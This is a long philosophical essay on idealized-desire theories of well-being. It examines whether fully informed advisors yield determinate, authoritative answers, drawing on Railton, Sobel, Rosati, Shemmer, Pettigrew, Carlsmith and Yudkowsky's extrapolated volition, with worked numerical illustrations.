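Dale Dorsey, in the abstract for a talk at the University of Michigan, says that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked how different its roles can be. Dorsey argues that the core of subjectivism requires us to idealize people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think. Carlsmith's examples show how the roles can differ. Alfred gains new information when he learns about the robot, while Harriet and Giovanni gain nothing new and the task is to find out which of their existing attitudes should give way. So a reason for giving people more facts may not be a reason for settling their conflicts in a particular way.

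### Condition by condition

Correcting mistakes about means is the easiest condition to defend, since every desire theorist can accept it. On the simple theory it is not even an idealization, because the mistaken plan is already bad for the person given her ends.

Sobel's argument supports requiring accurate information about the options, including acquaintance with what they would be like. It applies to Denny as well as Alfred, since Denny knows that the donation would save lives but has no vivid idea of what this means. It also limits how to correct him, because he would have to imagine playing the piano as vividly as the lives he could save. Otherwise the comparison would be like a tasting in which one flavour had to compete with toothpaste. Cindy's case is similar if we treat her theory as an option and its implications as part of what it is like.

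The argument does not obviously cover Betty, who may understand her cause correctly but is mistaken about the source of her own feelings. A theorist who wants to include this kind of self-knowledge can use a different justification, which Carlsmith is sympathetic to. Someone with full information has nothing left to learn about the world, and if there are no independent truths about value, she has no reason to delay her decision in case she learns more.

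Carlsmith doubts whether this applies to everyone. A man might care little about the truth and, given the chance, alter himself to keep his comforting illusions. Should his idealized self have to see the whole picture before deciding whether he may deceive himself? Railton's theory makes this less troubling, because only the advisor has the information, and the advisor could want the man to keep his illusions. The man might still object that someone who knows what he refuses to know should not decide for him.

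Sobel's argument justifies giving the advisor greater powers of thought and imagination only as far as an accurate picture requires, though it may require much greater powers.

Harsanyi's requirement of calm has a similarly limited defence. Fear may keep Ernesto from picturing his life after the escape, much as toothpaste keeps someone from tasting a flavour properly. To that extent, removing his fear makes his picture more accurate. But if he already sees both futures clearly and is still terrified, Sobel's argument gives no reason to prefer what he would want when calm. Carlsmith asks why we should consult people in a cool hour and not a hot one, and thinks the facts alone cannot answer this.

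Hubin's doubts about Smith's demand for coherence apply here too. Francene has a practical reason to break her circle, because it costs her money, but that reason does not determine which preference she should give up. Giovanni already knows the facts about suits and drowning children, and learning more might not help. Hume held that facts cannot determine what we should want for its own sake. Carlsmith concludes that if our present incomplete knowledge cannot settle a conflict between ends, complete knowledge cannot settle it either. A theorist can require coherence because most people want their values to fit together, but that wish is one desire among others, and the theorist has to explain why it should prevail over those it would eliminate.

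To prevent the advisor from despising the actual self and wishing her harm, a theorist might stipulate that the advisor's sole aim is the actual self's well-being. This would defeat the purpose of the theory. Heathwood objects that it is circular, because it explains what is good for someone as whatever a person who wants what is good for her would want. An advisor might become sympathetic through an accurate picture of the actual self's life, but the theorist cannot stipulate that sympathy.

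Accuracy does little to justify improving a person's character. In the ice cream test, cleaning the taster's palate helps us find out what she likes, but giving her a different palate would only reveal what someone else likes. The man who resents his brother would be miserable at the wedding. An advisor who no longer feels the resentment might judge the wedding by how much he would enjoy it himself, and so have a less accurate idea of what it would be like for the man.

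A defender of thicker conditions could reply that resentment distorts what the man sees, so that he hears insults in harmless remarks. But full information already corrects that mistake, since a thin advisor knows which remarks were harmless. The defender could also say that reconciliation is one of the options, and that nobody can picture it accurately without knowing what it is like not to feel the resentment. Sobel's argument supports this. It gives the advisor a reason to imagine life without the resentment as fully as he can and to weigh it against the life the man has, but not a reason to remain free of the resentment while he decides. Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadistic desire might supply one, if we let people's own attitudes determine how to idealize them, but Carlsmith points out that her wish and the sadistic desire are both just desires.

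Something similar is true of growing up longer with other people. Living among them for decades would teach a person what friendship, marriage and old age are like, which an accurate advisor needs to know. It would also change what she wants. Some of that change might come from what she learned about the options, and Sobel's argument allows that. The rest would come from admiration, habit or the wish to be liked, which is how Betty took up her cause. Other people's influence may still be good for someone's character, as Yudkowsky thought, but a theorist who includes it for that reason has to argue that it improves the person's ends.

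## Whether the conditions yield a determinate answer

A theorist who has justified every condition still has to show that an advisor who meets them would want something in particular for the actual self. Railton raised this problem in a note to *Moral Realism*. He worried that his description of A+, or the psychology of desire itself, might be too indefinite to settle what A+ would want, though ties did not trouble him. He suggested two ways to begin an answer and admitted that each rests on a big "if".

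### Railton's two ifs

One suggestion is to treat a large change in what someone knows as a series of small ones. We usually think there is a definite answer to how someone's desires would change if he learned one more thing. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, would no longer want to act on his craving for milk if he learned what milk would do to him. We could in principle add one belief at a time until Lonnie knew everything his advisor knows, and if each step has a definite result, so does the whole series. This works only if the order of the steps makes no difference. Otherwise, two series containing the same facts could produce advisors who want different things for Lonnie, and we could not tell from Railton's description which one to consult.

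Railton also suggests that beliefs and desires vary together. People who want very different careers or ways of life usually have very different beliefs, and as their beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to do so too. So if the description of A+ fixes everything A+ believes ("at least, given a choice of language", Railton adds), it may also fix most of what A+ wants. But this familiar pattern does not show that beliefs determine desires, since people may come to believe what suits their desires, and friends may grow alike in both because they spend time together.

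Railton can safely assume that the order in which a person learns plain facts about means does not matter, because the final choice depends only on the person's end and the complete set of facts. Suppose a man wants a quiet summer and is choosing between a cottage and a flat. He learns that a road crew will be working outside the cottage until September, and that the flat looks onto a walled garden. He may change his mind along the way, but once he knows both facts he will take the flat, whichever he learned first, because he still wants quiet.

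### A year in the monastery, a year in the city

The order in which a person learns things can matter when learning also changes what he wants. In an example with invented numbers, let x measure a man's taste for solitude on a scale from 0 to 1. He prefers a solitary life when x is above 0.5 and a sociable one when it is below, and he starts at exactly 0.5. His advisor has to know what both lives are like, so we imagine the man spending a year in a monastery and a year in a city. Each year draws him towards the life he is leading. The monastery moves him halfway to 1, so x becomes (x + 1)/2, and the city moves him halfway to 0, so x becomes x/2.

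| Order | Start | After one year | After two years | What this advisor prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery, then city | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | A sociable life |
| City, then monastery | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | A solitary life |

Both advisors have had the same two experiences but want opposite things for the man, which is a case of path dependence. Averaging their tastes gives 0.5, a tie. But neither advisor finds the two lives equally appealing, so this is not the kind of tie Railton accepted.

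The man's original taste has almost no influence on the advice. Going to the monastery first takes him to (x + 1)/4, which is below 0.5 unless he started at 1. Going to the city first takes him to x/4 + 1/2, which is above 0.5 unless he started at 0. If he keeps alternating, his taste settles into a cycle of one third after each year in the city and two thirds after each year in the monastery, so even after a century his advice would depend on where he had spent the last year.

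Tastes need not behave like this. If the monastery always added a tenth to the man's taste for solitude and the city always took a tenth away, he would end up with the same taste whichever came first. How human tastes respond is a question for psychology, but ordinary lives give some reason to expect order to matter. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines someone who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and falls in with libertarians. Had he met someone else first, he might have come to care about other things. Carlsmith thinks that what a person cares about may still depend on such chance events even if he eventually reads every book and has every experience.

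Sobel's ice cream testers could keep the order of the flavours from affecting the taster's judgments by having her clear her palate between them. The effects of a year of silence would be harder to remove, unless the man could forget it.

### Forgetting one life to judge another

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make us unable to experience another without bias. He thought the most plausible advisor would live one life, forget it before living the next, and recover all the memories at the end.

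In the illustration, amnesia would let the man begin both years at 0.5. He would leave the monastery at 0.75 and the city at 0.25. When both memories return, he has to use some taste to compare the two lives, but the procedure doesn't determine which one. Sobel's own objection is that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. Someone who lived as a monk and then recovers that memory among hundreds of others may remember the prayers without the faith that made them matter to him. His judgment of the monk's life might then be no better than that of someone who had read a good memoir.

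Sobel also doubted that the advisor could endure the procedure. Living and forgetting so many lives might drive him insane, and then we would have no reason to follow his advice. We could require the advisor to stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to set the standard of her good would go insane, and then nobody would meet the conditions.

Railton can reasonably answer the worry about insanity by saying that A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and so would not break down as an ordinary person would. But the more the advisor's mind differs from the actual self's, the less we can learn from his reactions about what would suit her. Another reply is that the advisor does not need to live the lives, because he could know what each is like without taking on the outlook of the person who leads it. Rosati and defenders of full information disagree about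 whether this is possible.

### One advisor for very different lives

Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach does not change a person's tastes, but Rosati argues, according to Norlin (1995), that choosing between a life spent caring about other people's feelings and one spent stubbornly ignoring them means deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. Normally, a person must already have the right character to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer one. On this argument, no fully informed advisor could have a preference between such lives, so the problem is not that these advisors disagree.

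Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Some ordinary evidence supports Norlin, since novelists write convincingly about saints and brutes who would never understand each other, and the novelists still have preferences between them. But a novelist's understanding probably falls short of the full appreciation that Rosati has in mind.

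Norlin also points out that the argument applies only to advisors who know everything about their options. Rosati might accept an advisor who knows as much as the actual self can know. Such an advisor could exist, but she might not be determinate, because what a person can know depends partly on the sensibilities she has developed. A woman who has spent ten years nursing the sick can understand things about a sympathetic life that she could not before, and may have lost her grasp of what it is like not to notice other people's pain.

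### The same facts in different pictures

*Brandt's Definition of Good* (Velleman 1988) raises a difficulty that would remain even if an advisor could learn all the facts in any order without harm. The same facts may move a person differently depending on how she represents them. A patient may want an operation when she thinks of the ninety people in a hundred who survive it, and refuse it when she thinks of the ten who die. Brandt required people to represent facts in an ideally vivid way, but she could imagine both outcomes equally vividly. More information would not help, because she has the same information in both cases.

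Railton remarks that A+ has definite beliefs only given a choice of language, so the same problem could arise. If a change in how A+ expresses his beliefs also changes what he wants, a complete list of the facts does not determine his desires.

Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives an example that is harder to dismiss as a trick of wording. Jackie is happily married and does not know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in the same position and thinks the woman's life is pitiable. Later that day, she discovers the affair. She may now judge that her own life is not pitiable, because she has friendships, pleasures and projects that she had undervalued. Campbell asks whether her first judgment was impartial or hasty and cold, and whether her second is more sensitive or only a defence against pain.

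Jackie knows the main facts both times. Her advisor would know them too, but could view her life either as a spectator views a film or as Jackie views it herself. Railton asks what A+ would want if he were about to take A's place, which favours Jackie's own point of view. This narrows the range of answers, but a person who has just discovered an affair can still see her life in more than one way.

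### Advisors at different times

People's outlooks change as they age, so the fully informed version of a woman at twenty may want something different for her from the fully informed version at sixty. Sobel objects that she then has many advisors and no obvious way to choose among them. Giving authority to her advisor at one age would be arbitrary, and showing that they all agree would take a substantial argument. If we combine their wishes, we need a rule for settling their disagreements.

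Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band and express emotions through music. She has lost this desire completely and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a new band and a university offers her a place. Railton can say that physics is good for her now, because he ties a person's good at a given time to the facts about her at that time. But he sets aside questions about how interests evolve, which matter here because either choice will affect Blandine for decades and she may lose interest in physics too.

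Deciding which advisor to consult is even harder when the person's choice determines who they will become. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher who can take a teaching post in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. Bykvist also describes the reverse case, in which someone is unsure whether to marry. If he marries, he will acquire perfectionist ideas about marriage and prefer to be single, but if he stays single, his standards will be less exacting and he will prefer to be married.

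Full information can settle some of these cases. A bachelor who knows that marriage would disappoint him may see no point in marrying and lose the wish to do so. Bykvist accepts this for people who want to be married only if they will still want it later. But some people want to marry because they believe that matrimony is sacred, whatever they may come to feel about it. Bykvist himself wants to be honest in the future even if he becomes a dishonest person who has stopped caring. People can keep such ideals even when they know exactly how their feelings will change, because the ideals are not conditional on their continuing to hold them. So the fully informed versions of the possible selves may still disagree.

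Bykvist argues that there is a further problem besides disagreement, which is that two natural principles can contradict each other. He represents a person's attitude to a life as a number, which is positive if she favours the life, negative if she dislikes it, and zero if she is indifferent.

| | Attitude to the first life | Attitude to the second life |
|---|---|---|
| While leading the first life | 0 | −2 |
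| While leading the second life | 8 | 6 |

This person prefers the first life whichever one she leads, which seems enough to make it better for her. But it also seems that a life is good for someone only if she favours it while living it. She is indifferent to the first life while living it, and she favours the second while living that. So the second life is good for her and the first is not, which means the first cannot be better. Bykvist concludes that we should decide which life is better for someone using only her attitude to each life while she is leading it, not her preferences between lives.

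If he is right, an advisor who compares several lives from the outside has no special authority. A defender of Railton could answer that the advisor can consider how the person would feel in each life, and recommend the second because she would be glad to be living it. The advisor might do so, but Railton's conditions do not require it, since the weight the advisor gives to her future gladness depends on the advisor's own desires.

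Pettigrew, writing about rational decision-making rather than well-being, proposes that people whose values change choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. This requires a way to compare how strongly different selves care about things, and a way to set the weights. The second part of his book is about the weights, including how much a person's past values should count and whether she may discount those of her distant future. In the monastery illustration, equal weights produce a tie, and any other weights favour whichever advisor has the larger share. We would therefore have to justify the weights without appealing to the man's taste for solitude, because they are supposed to settle how much that taste counts.

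### A parliament of selves

We could also let the advisors vote. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is right might imagine a parliament of delegates representing the different theories. Writers on extrapolated volition have adapted the idea to a single person. A computer would simulate many versions of her, starting at different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament, vote on choices about her life and trade with one another.

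The parliament gives advisors from different times a way to reach a joint answer. No member has to forget anything or live more than one life, so Sobel's worries about amnesia and insanity do not arise in the same form. Trading can also achieve more than averaging. Suppose the member who ended up in the monastery cares most about silence at home, while the one who ended up in the city cares most about being near friends. They could agree that the man should take a quiet flat in the middle of town.

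But each member knows only one life from the inside and may misjudge the others. If Sobel is right that people can judge some lives only by living them, no member can compare its own life with all the rest. The result also depends on who the members are. Ten experiences can occur in 3,628,800 orders, so any computer would probably have to work with a sample of the person's possible lives. If most of those lives would drive her mad, a random sample would give the mad members a majority. Members might also pursue their own interests, for instance by arguing for whichever life would make the actual self most like them.

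People who propose such parliaments rarely say how the voting would work, and presumably have in mind the best procedures available. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can identify the best procedures without already assuming some values. If we ask the person to choose the rules, she may be as divided about which are best as she is about her life, and we cannot settle that by a vote under the best rules.

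If the parliament's decisions made things good for her, what is good for her would vary with the sample and the voting rules. This variation is less of a problem if an AI uses the decisions only as evidence of what is good for her. Most of us would know more about what we value if we learned how such a parliament had voted.

### Heroin, and the judgment of one's present self

Yudkowsky endorsed this approach in an online discussion of Sobel's objections. He said he had always meant the AI to consider a spread of possible selves, and that Bostrom's parliament was the best model anyone had proposed. In his view, the only limit on the number of voices was what the hardware could handle.

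He gave a different answer to the problem that no one person could live all the lives being compared without bias. He denied that the correct judgment of a life is always the one a person would make after living it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it a great idea, but he does not want an AI to give him heroin now for that reason. He wants the AI to work out how he would judge, by his current values, the experiences he might have. He already cares about satisfying desires he may acquire later, so new tastes can still count. The AI would model the whole range of possible lives, forget nothing, and not have to take on the outlook of the person who leads each one.

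On this approach, we would ask what the man wants today, given an accurate picture of what each year would do to him. We would not have to choose between the man who ended in the monastery and the one who ended in the city. This is closer to Railton than to the rest of Yudkowsky's conditions, because we would judge the options by the person's present outlook.

It gives a clear result when the person's present values are clear. Almost everyone has values that count against acquiring a heroin addiction, and few people have any that count against acquiring a taste for pineapple. Many important choices lie between these cases. Pettigrew writes that he has struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He knows that parenthood would leave him less time for friends, which he would dislike as he is now. He has also seen friends become parents and come to value time with their children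 more than time with their friends. He does not know whether to treat this prospect as a reason to adopt, because he is unsure about his present values.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had moved Sobel's problem more than he had solved it. The AI would still have to turn a messy model of a person into a coherent set of values. He also had no good idea how to build a model that has values about conscious experiences without being conscious itself.

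### No separate store of values

Yudkowsky's answer assumes that a person's current values are definite enough to judge all these lives. Clippy's values would be, because Clippy is a paperclip-making robot with its goal written in a slot. We could teach Clippy things in any order and check the slot after each step. If one series of lessons made Clippy want staples, we could tell from the slot that the lessons had gone wrong.

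Carlsmith thinks that people have no separate store of values to check against, so we cannot hold one fixed while raising a person's knowledge. We also cannot require an idealization to leave her values unchanged, because on the theories Carlsmith is discussing, her values, or at least the ones with authority, are whatever the idealization produces.

This explains why the monastery example is hard to resolve. If the man had a true taste for solitude recorded somewhere, we could see whether 0.375 or 0.625 was closer to it. His original 0.5 is a doubtful record, because it came from the accidents of his life so far, and we consult an advisor partly to correct for such accidents.

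A person might still have a definite plan for working out what she values, even if she has not yet carried it out. Carlsmith calls this a very substantive interpretation of how people behave. In his example, Bob would set up a different kind of parliament depending on the weather, his breakfast or the order in which he had read certain books. If we asked Bob which of these circumstances best reflected his real plan, his answer might depend on them too.

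Carlsmith is describing a possibility, and Bob may be unusual. But if Carlsmith is right that people have no separate store of values, nobody can rule the possibility out in advance by claiming that idealization only uncovers values they already had. We would have to find out how much people's conclusions vary.

### How much agreement is enough

The disagreements might disappear if the advisors thought for long enough. Carlsmith considers ten copies of a person who think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after another thousand. He cannot see why we should stop there rather than use a hundred copies or a billion years. The choice would not matter if, beyond some point, more thinking never changed the result. Such convergence is possible, and Carlsmith says it would be convenient, but the cycle between one third and two thirds shows that extra time does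 not guarantee it.

The advisors could disagree about many things and still agree about others. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or producing as much helium as possible. If almost all of them reject a life, he would be making a mistake in choosing it, even if they disagree about the alternatives. The two advisors in the monastery illustration might both want the man to avoid prison and keep up with his sister. We could say that one life is definitely better for a person than another if every acceptable advisor prefers it, and that there is no definite answer if they disagree.

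This gives an incomplete ranking of lives, but that may not be a flaw in the theory. Some people are bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else, and a theory of baldness that supplied one would be suspect. A person's good may be vague in a similar way. Carlsmith suggests that an idealizer might tolerate even a great deal of indeterminacy. Campbell similarly thinks his own model for comparing the experience of different lives should rank them accurately, even if the ranking is not perfectly precise.

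The comparison with baldness has limits, because people rarely need to know whether a borderline head is bald, but they consult advisors, real or imagined, precisely about borderline choices such as whether to marry or change career. Nobody needs a fully informed self to settle the obvious cases. The theory may also give fewer determinate answers if we admit more advisors as acceptable, because each new one can only remove something from what they all agree on.

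How serious this is depends on what the theory is for. An AI that follows Yudkowsky's advice can act on the points of agreement and keep the other options open, and is useful even if these are few. Someone who wants to know whether to enter a monastery gets no help from the theory if his advisors disagree about it.

### Whether thicker conditions help

Thin conditions already allow path dependence, because full information includes acquaintance with lives that may change the person. Thick conditions change the person deliberately, but that may not make the result less predictable. Yudkowsky says that the wish to be a better person can either raise or reduce spread, his measure of unpredictability, and the illustration can show how.

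Suppose the man starts from 0.5 as before and, wherever he ends up after his two years, wishes his taste for solitude were 0.7. If becoming more the person he wishes to be closes half the distance to 0.7, the advisor who ended in the city moves from 0.375 to about 0.54, and the one who ended in the monastery moves from 0.625 to about 0.66. Both now favour a solitary life, and the gap between them has halved because the man's second-order desire is steadier than his taste.

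Suppose that his two years also change the wish. If he ends in the monastery, he wishes his taste were 0.9, and if he ends in the city, he wishes it were 0.1. Closing half the distance to the wish takes the monastery advisor to about 0.76 and the city advisor to about 0.24, so the gap between them more than doubles, from 0.25 to about 0.53.

The condition makes the answer more definite for people with settled ideals and less definite for the rest. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. His friend Gail has the balance he wants, and he is sure that he would grow more like her if they spent more time together. Because Giang knows whom he wants to resemble, we can predict fairly well who he would become. We can predict much less about someone who cannot decide whether to be more like Gail or more like an ascetic uncle.

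*CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a post about combining the wishes of all humankind, is more pessimistic. It argues that extrapolating further makes coherence harder, because people think about who they wish they were in terms of abstract, distant ideals and reach widely varying conclusions. A commenter adds that people's minds differ less when reality constrains them than when they fantasize. This is plausible for a single person too. Someone may know exactly how she wants to behave towards her mother next week, but have several incompatible pictures of the person she would like to be in thirty years.

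Another commenter proposes finding what people's wishes have in common first and extrapolating afterwards. Applied to one person, this would mean settling her conflicts as she is now and then adding knowledge and growth. Yudkowsky's procedure extrapolates first and then acts on whatever turns out to be coherent. The order can change the result. A woman torn between her religion and her career might settle the conflict today in favour of the religion, and further growth might build on that choice. If she grew first, she might lose her faith and have no conflict to settle. Theorists who use several conditions therefore have to choose the order in which to apply them.

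Thinking faster is likely to help a person choose means, since there is often a best plan to find. It may do little to settle conflicts between ends that can be reconciled in several ways, since a quicker mind would also find more ways to reconcile them. Yudkowsky expected that if Fred the hunter-gatherer was educated for years in several parallel histories, the resulting Freds would not write the same code for an AI, and would probably write different AIs.

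The effect of growing up with others depends on who they are. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work, and the police would give her very little freedom. But people tend to absorb the values of those they work with, so she would probably come to value conformity more if she joined. Her advisor may therefore be content with police work if we extrapolate her among police officers, but may still find it stifling if we extrapolate her among conservationists. Living together could make the wishes of people in the same group more alike, while making Aneri's wishes depend heavily on which group she was in.

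Yudkowsky thought that real-world social interaction was probably too complex to predict, though no more so than the development of one person. He therefore wanted the AI to rely only on the predictable parts of an extrapolation and, where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, to leave the options open and wait for them to decide. An AI can wait for Aneri to choose a career, but a philosopher who defines her good by what her advisors want has to say something about her good now, and must accept that neither career is better for her if the advisors disagree.

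## Whether the advisor still speaks for the person

Even if all of Aneri's advisors agreed about her career, she might not care what they wanted. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, desire theories rest on the intuition that the ends we use to evaluate someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own. Each improvement to the advisor risks making the advisor's ends completely alien to the person's, and new information can do this as easily as a new character can.

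### The blunt friend

Connie Rosati raised this problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). In one of her examples, as Norlin describes it, a woman freely tells her friends about their faults and failures. To be fully informed, her advisor must understand how uncomfortable this makes them, which requires empathy that the woman herself lacks. If her advisor wants her to be gentler, she may feel no inclination to listen, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate wants her to.

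The example is a problem for Railton because he did not intend to change anyone's character. If Rosati is right, some facts are available only to someone with certain emotional capacities, so an advisor's character may change in learning them, even though no condition specifies that change.

A defender could say that the advisor needs to understand the friends' discomfort but need not share it. A con artist may know exactly how much a remark will hurt and not mind at all. If the advisor can be like this, she could know everything and remain as indifferent as the blunt woman. But most people who vividly imagine someone else's distress come to care about it at least a little, and Railton left the question of such effects to psychology.

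The advisor's greater knowledge may not explain why the woman should listen, since she may already know that her friends wince, and all she lacks may be concern for them. Another answer is that the advisor is the woman herself, improved. Shemmer reports Rosati's reply that the woman may deny this, though Rosati does not insist that the two be the same person in the ordinary sense. Rosati allows that a fully informed standpoint can have authority for us if it addresses the concerns that made us look for one. If the woman has noticed that her friends no longer call and wonders why, her advisor's understanding of their feelings is what she needs. But if she is content with her friendships and only wants advice about where to live, she did not ask for an advisor with different feelings about her friends.

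Rosati also worries that learning so much would change a person in too many ways for us to be sure that none of the new traits was repugnant. Beaulieu replies by treating personal ideals as part of a person's motivations, but this helps with the blunt woman only if kindness is already one of her ideals.

### What a person could care about on an ordinary day

Rosati kept some idealization rather than concluding that people's good is whatever they want now. In the 1995 article she described "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), she argued that a person's good has to suit that person, and that nothing can suit a person who is incapable of caring about it. She then proposed a two-tier requirement.

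The first tier resembles Railton's test. Something can be good for a woman only if, under suitable conditions, she would care about it for her actual self when she considers that self's circumstances as someone about to be in them. On the second tier, conditions count as suitable only if what she would want under those conditions is something she would care about under ordinary optimal conditions. Ordinary optimal conditions are ones that people can normally reach. The woman is awake, calm, not drugged or hypnotized, and not overlooking information she could easily get.

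The man who has never tasted pineapple passes easily, because on an ordinary day he would be interested to hear that he would love it. The blunt woman may not pass. If she thinks calmly about her friends and still does not care what an empathetic version of herself would want, that version's wishes do not show that gentleness is good for her.

Railton predicted that people would feel some pull once they were convinced of what their advisors wanted for them, whereas Rosati requires something like this pull. When someone feels no pull, Railton can say that this doesn't change what is good for her, while Rosati would say that we have consulted the wrong advisor. Norlin thinks that, for anyone who accepts that people's goods are relative to them, the choice between full and limited information is mostly a matter of detail, but in the blunt woman's case that choice decides whether gentleness is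 good for her.

The drawback of Rosati's proposal is that a person's ordinary self decides which conditions to trust. *On the limits of idealized values* warns that relying on people's actual attitudes in this way makes their preferences about how to improve themselves infallible, since those preferences select the procedure that judges everything else they want. One person might choose a procedure that locks in his beliefs early and leaves him permanently deceived. Another might be happy to look at a pattern of whirling pixels that will scramble his values. Rosati's ordinary conditions rule out panic and carelessness, but a calm, well-informed person can still be a poor judge of whom to trust.

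Letting the advisor vouch for the procedure that produced him would be no better. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, because he would believe it had shown him what matters. Carlsmith concludes that this kind of approval is too easy to get.

Not everyone accepts that a person's good must be able to engage that person. Rosati offered five arguments for such a requirement, and Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, credits Sarch with important criticisms of them. Hawkins suspects that few people feel torn on this question. Those who find the requirement compelling are rarely troubled by the supposed counterexamples, and the two camps may never persuade each other.

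### Advice that someone could justify

Shemmer reaches a similar restriction without assuming that a person's good must attract them. He starts from a gap in Railton's account, which gives the advisor no standard for adjusting his wishes to suit the actual self. Without such adjustment, those wishes might reflect only what the advisor likes, just as John's wish that his neighbour clean their shared path more often reflects John's goals and not the neighbour's good. Shemmer thinks that leaving out whatever the actual self would not enjoy, such as wine too fine for his palate, would use the notions of pleasure and well-being that the theory is supposed to explain.

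Shemmer therefore requires that the advisor have good reason to want the actual self to have a given desire. The advisor must also be able, in principle, to justify the advice to the actual self, or at least to someone the actual self has good reason to trust. Without such a justification, Shemmer says, the advice becomes an imposition.

In one of Shemmer's examples, a man is about to drink what he thinks is gin, but the glass contains bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. His advisor wants him to want not to drink it. But everything the man knows supports drinking it, so if he simply lost the desire, his mind would have changed for no reason he could understand. A reasonable advisor would not want to disrupt his psychology like that just to spare him a mouthful of lemonade. If the man first learned everything the advisor knows, he would become the advisor, and we would learn only what is good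 for the advisor. Shemmer proposes that the advisor should want the man to have only the desires that would be rational for him to adopt once he learned that the advisor wanted him to have them.

This problem depends on taking literally Railton's phrase about what a person would want himself to *want*. Railton also speaks of what a person would want himself to pursue, and the advisor could simply want the man to put the glass down. But Shemmer's question about what the advisor could justify does not depend on the literal reading.

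If a man is about to drink a glass of petrol, it is easy to justify advising him not to, because someone can show him evidence that it is petrol and he would rather not die. Advice is harder to justify when it depends on a preference he lacks. Suppose he has eaten only chocolate ice cream, and his advisor has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer says that tasting vanilla caused this preference without providing a reason for it, so the advisor has no reason to offer the man unless vanilla serves something he already wants. The man would prefer vanilla if he tried it, but he does not prefer it now, and on a desire theory a preference he doesn't have cannot make anything good for him.

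Shemmer adds that nobody can check some of the advisor's reports. The advisor may say that a mango gives exactly the same delight as the man's favourite ice cream, but neither the man nor anyone he trusts can compare the two experiences. The advisor's tastes may also keep changing as he gains new experience, and advice based on them would then keep changing too. The only stable advice he can justify rests on the man's own ends and public information about how to achieve them.

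This leaves out a lot that seems good for people. In another of Shemmer's cases, a man in the mood for an action film goes to the latest Bond film. It is a good action film, but while watching it he finds he wants something subtler, and he leaves wishing he had seen a drama. Nothing he could have learned beforehand would have required him to change his mind. In a harsher case, a man hates gay people, more from deep feeling than from belief. His advisor spends two weeks stuck on an island with a gay man, comes to respect gay people, and wants to move to San Francisco. The advisor thinks that prejudice is keeping the actual self from being happy, and most readers will agree. But the actual self can only conclude that the island has driven his advisor insane. On Shemmer's reading of Railton, giving up the prejudice is therefore not good for him. Shemmer thinks we must give up either the theory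 or our intuitions about such cases.

He is probably too strict about the ice cream. People commonly want to discover new things they will like, as the visitors in Sobel's example do when they ask locals about restaurants, and this wish requires no theory of pleasure. A man who has it has good reason to try vanilla when he hears that someone with his own palate loved it. The prejudiced man cannot reason this way, because he denies that the advisor's reactions to gay people are his own. Both cases depend on whether the actual self can recognize the advisor's reactions as a guide to his own.

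Shemmer needs the advisor's reasoning to make sense because he takes the advisor's wishes to determine what is good for the actual self. Railton can also reply, more generally, that facts about the filmgoer make the drama better for him, whether or not anyone could have convinced him beforehand. But then the filmgoer may have no reason he could see to take the advice, which was Rosati's concern.

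### Better off dead

An advisor might also think so little of the actual self's life that he would not want it to continue. This is the last of four objections in Sobel's 1994 article on full information. crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser explain it using the example of an accident that causes severe mental damage. People imagining life after such an accident may be unable to judge it fairly because they compare it with life before. Similarly, an advisor who has experienced a kind of perfection may conclude that someone leading an ordinary life would be better off dead. Sobel accepts that death is sometimes good for someone, but he objects that the advisor would be measuring the distance between the two lives, not how good the lesser life is for the person who has it. According to crazy88 and Muehlhauser, a parliament of simulated selves might have the same problem.

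Yudkowsky suggested that the advisor sees an ordinary life as a terrible fall because people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they currently stand. According to prospect theory, from behavioural economics, a loss also hurts roughly two to two and a half times as much as an equal gain pleases. Experimenters can exploit this to lead people into circular preferences, like Francene's about her holidays. An AI deriving a consistent set of values from someone would therefore have to convert gains and losses into values for the outcomes themselves. It would also give the advisor an accurate model of the original person. The advisor would then stop seeing an ordinary life as a terrible fall, and would know how much joy an improvement would bring to the person living it.

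Suppose, with invented numbers, the advisor's life is worth 100, the actual self's is worth 10 and being dead is worth 0, and the advisor counts losses double. Moving into the actual self's life would be a loss of 90, which he counts as −180. Death would be a loss of 100, which he counts as −200, so he still prefers the life. He recommends death only if he treats the two losses differently. He may count the life as −180 because he imagines grieving every day for what he has lost, and count death as 0 because the dead do not grieve. This is a mistake, because the actual self has never had the advisor's life and does not grieve for it.

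So an accurate model of the actual self matters more than removing loss aversion. Railton could require such a model without adding a condition, since full information includes how the actual self feels about his own life. Sobel's accuracy argument also supports this requirement, because an advisor who imagines that the actual self grieves when he doesn't has a false picture of his life.

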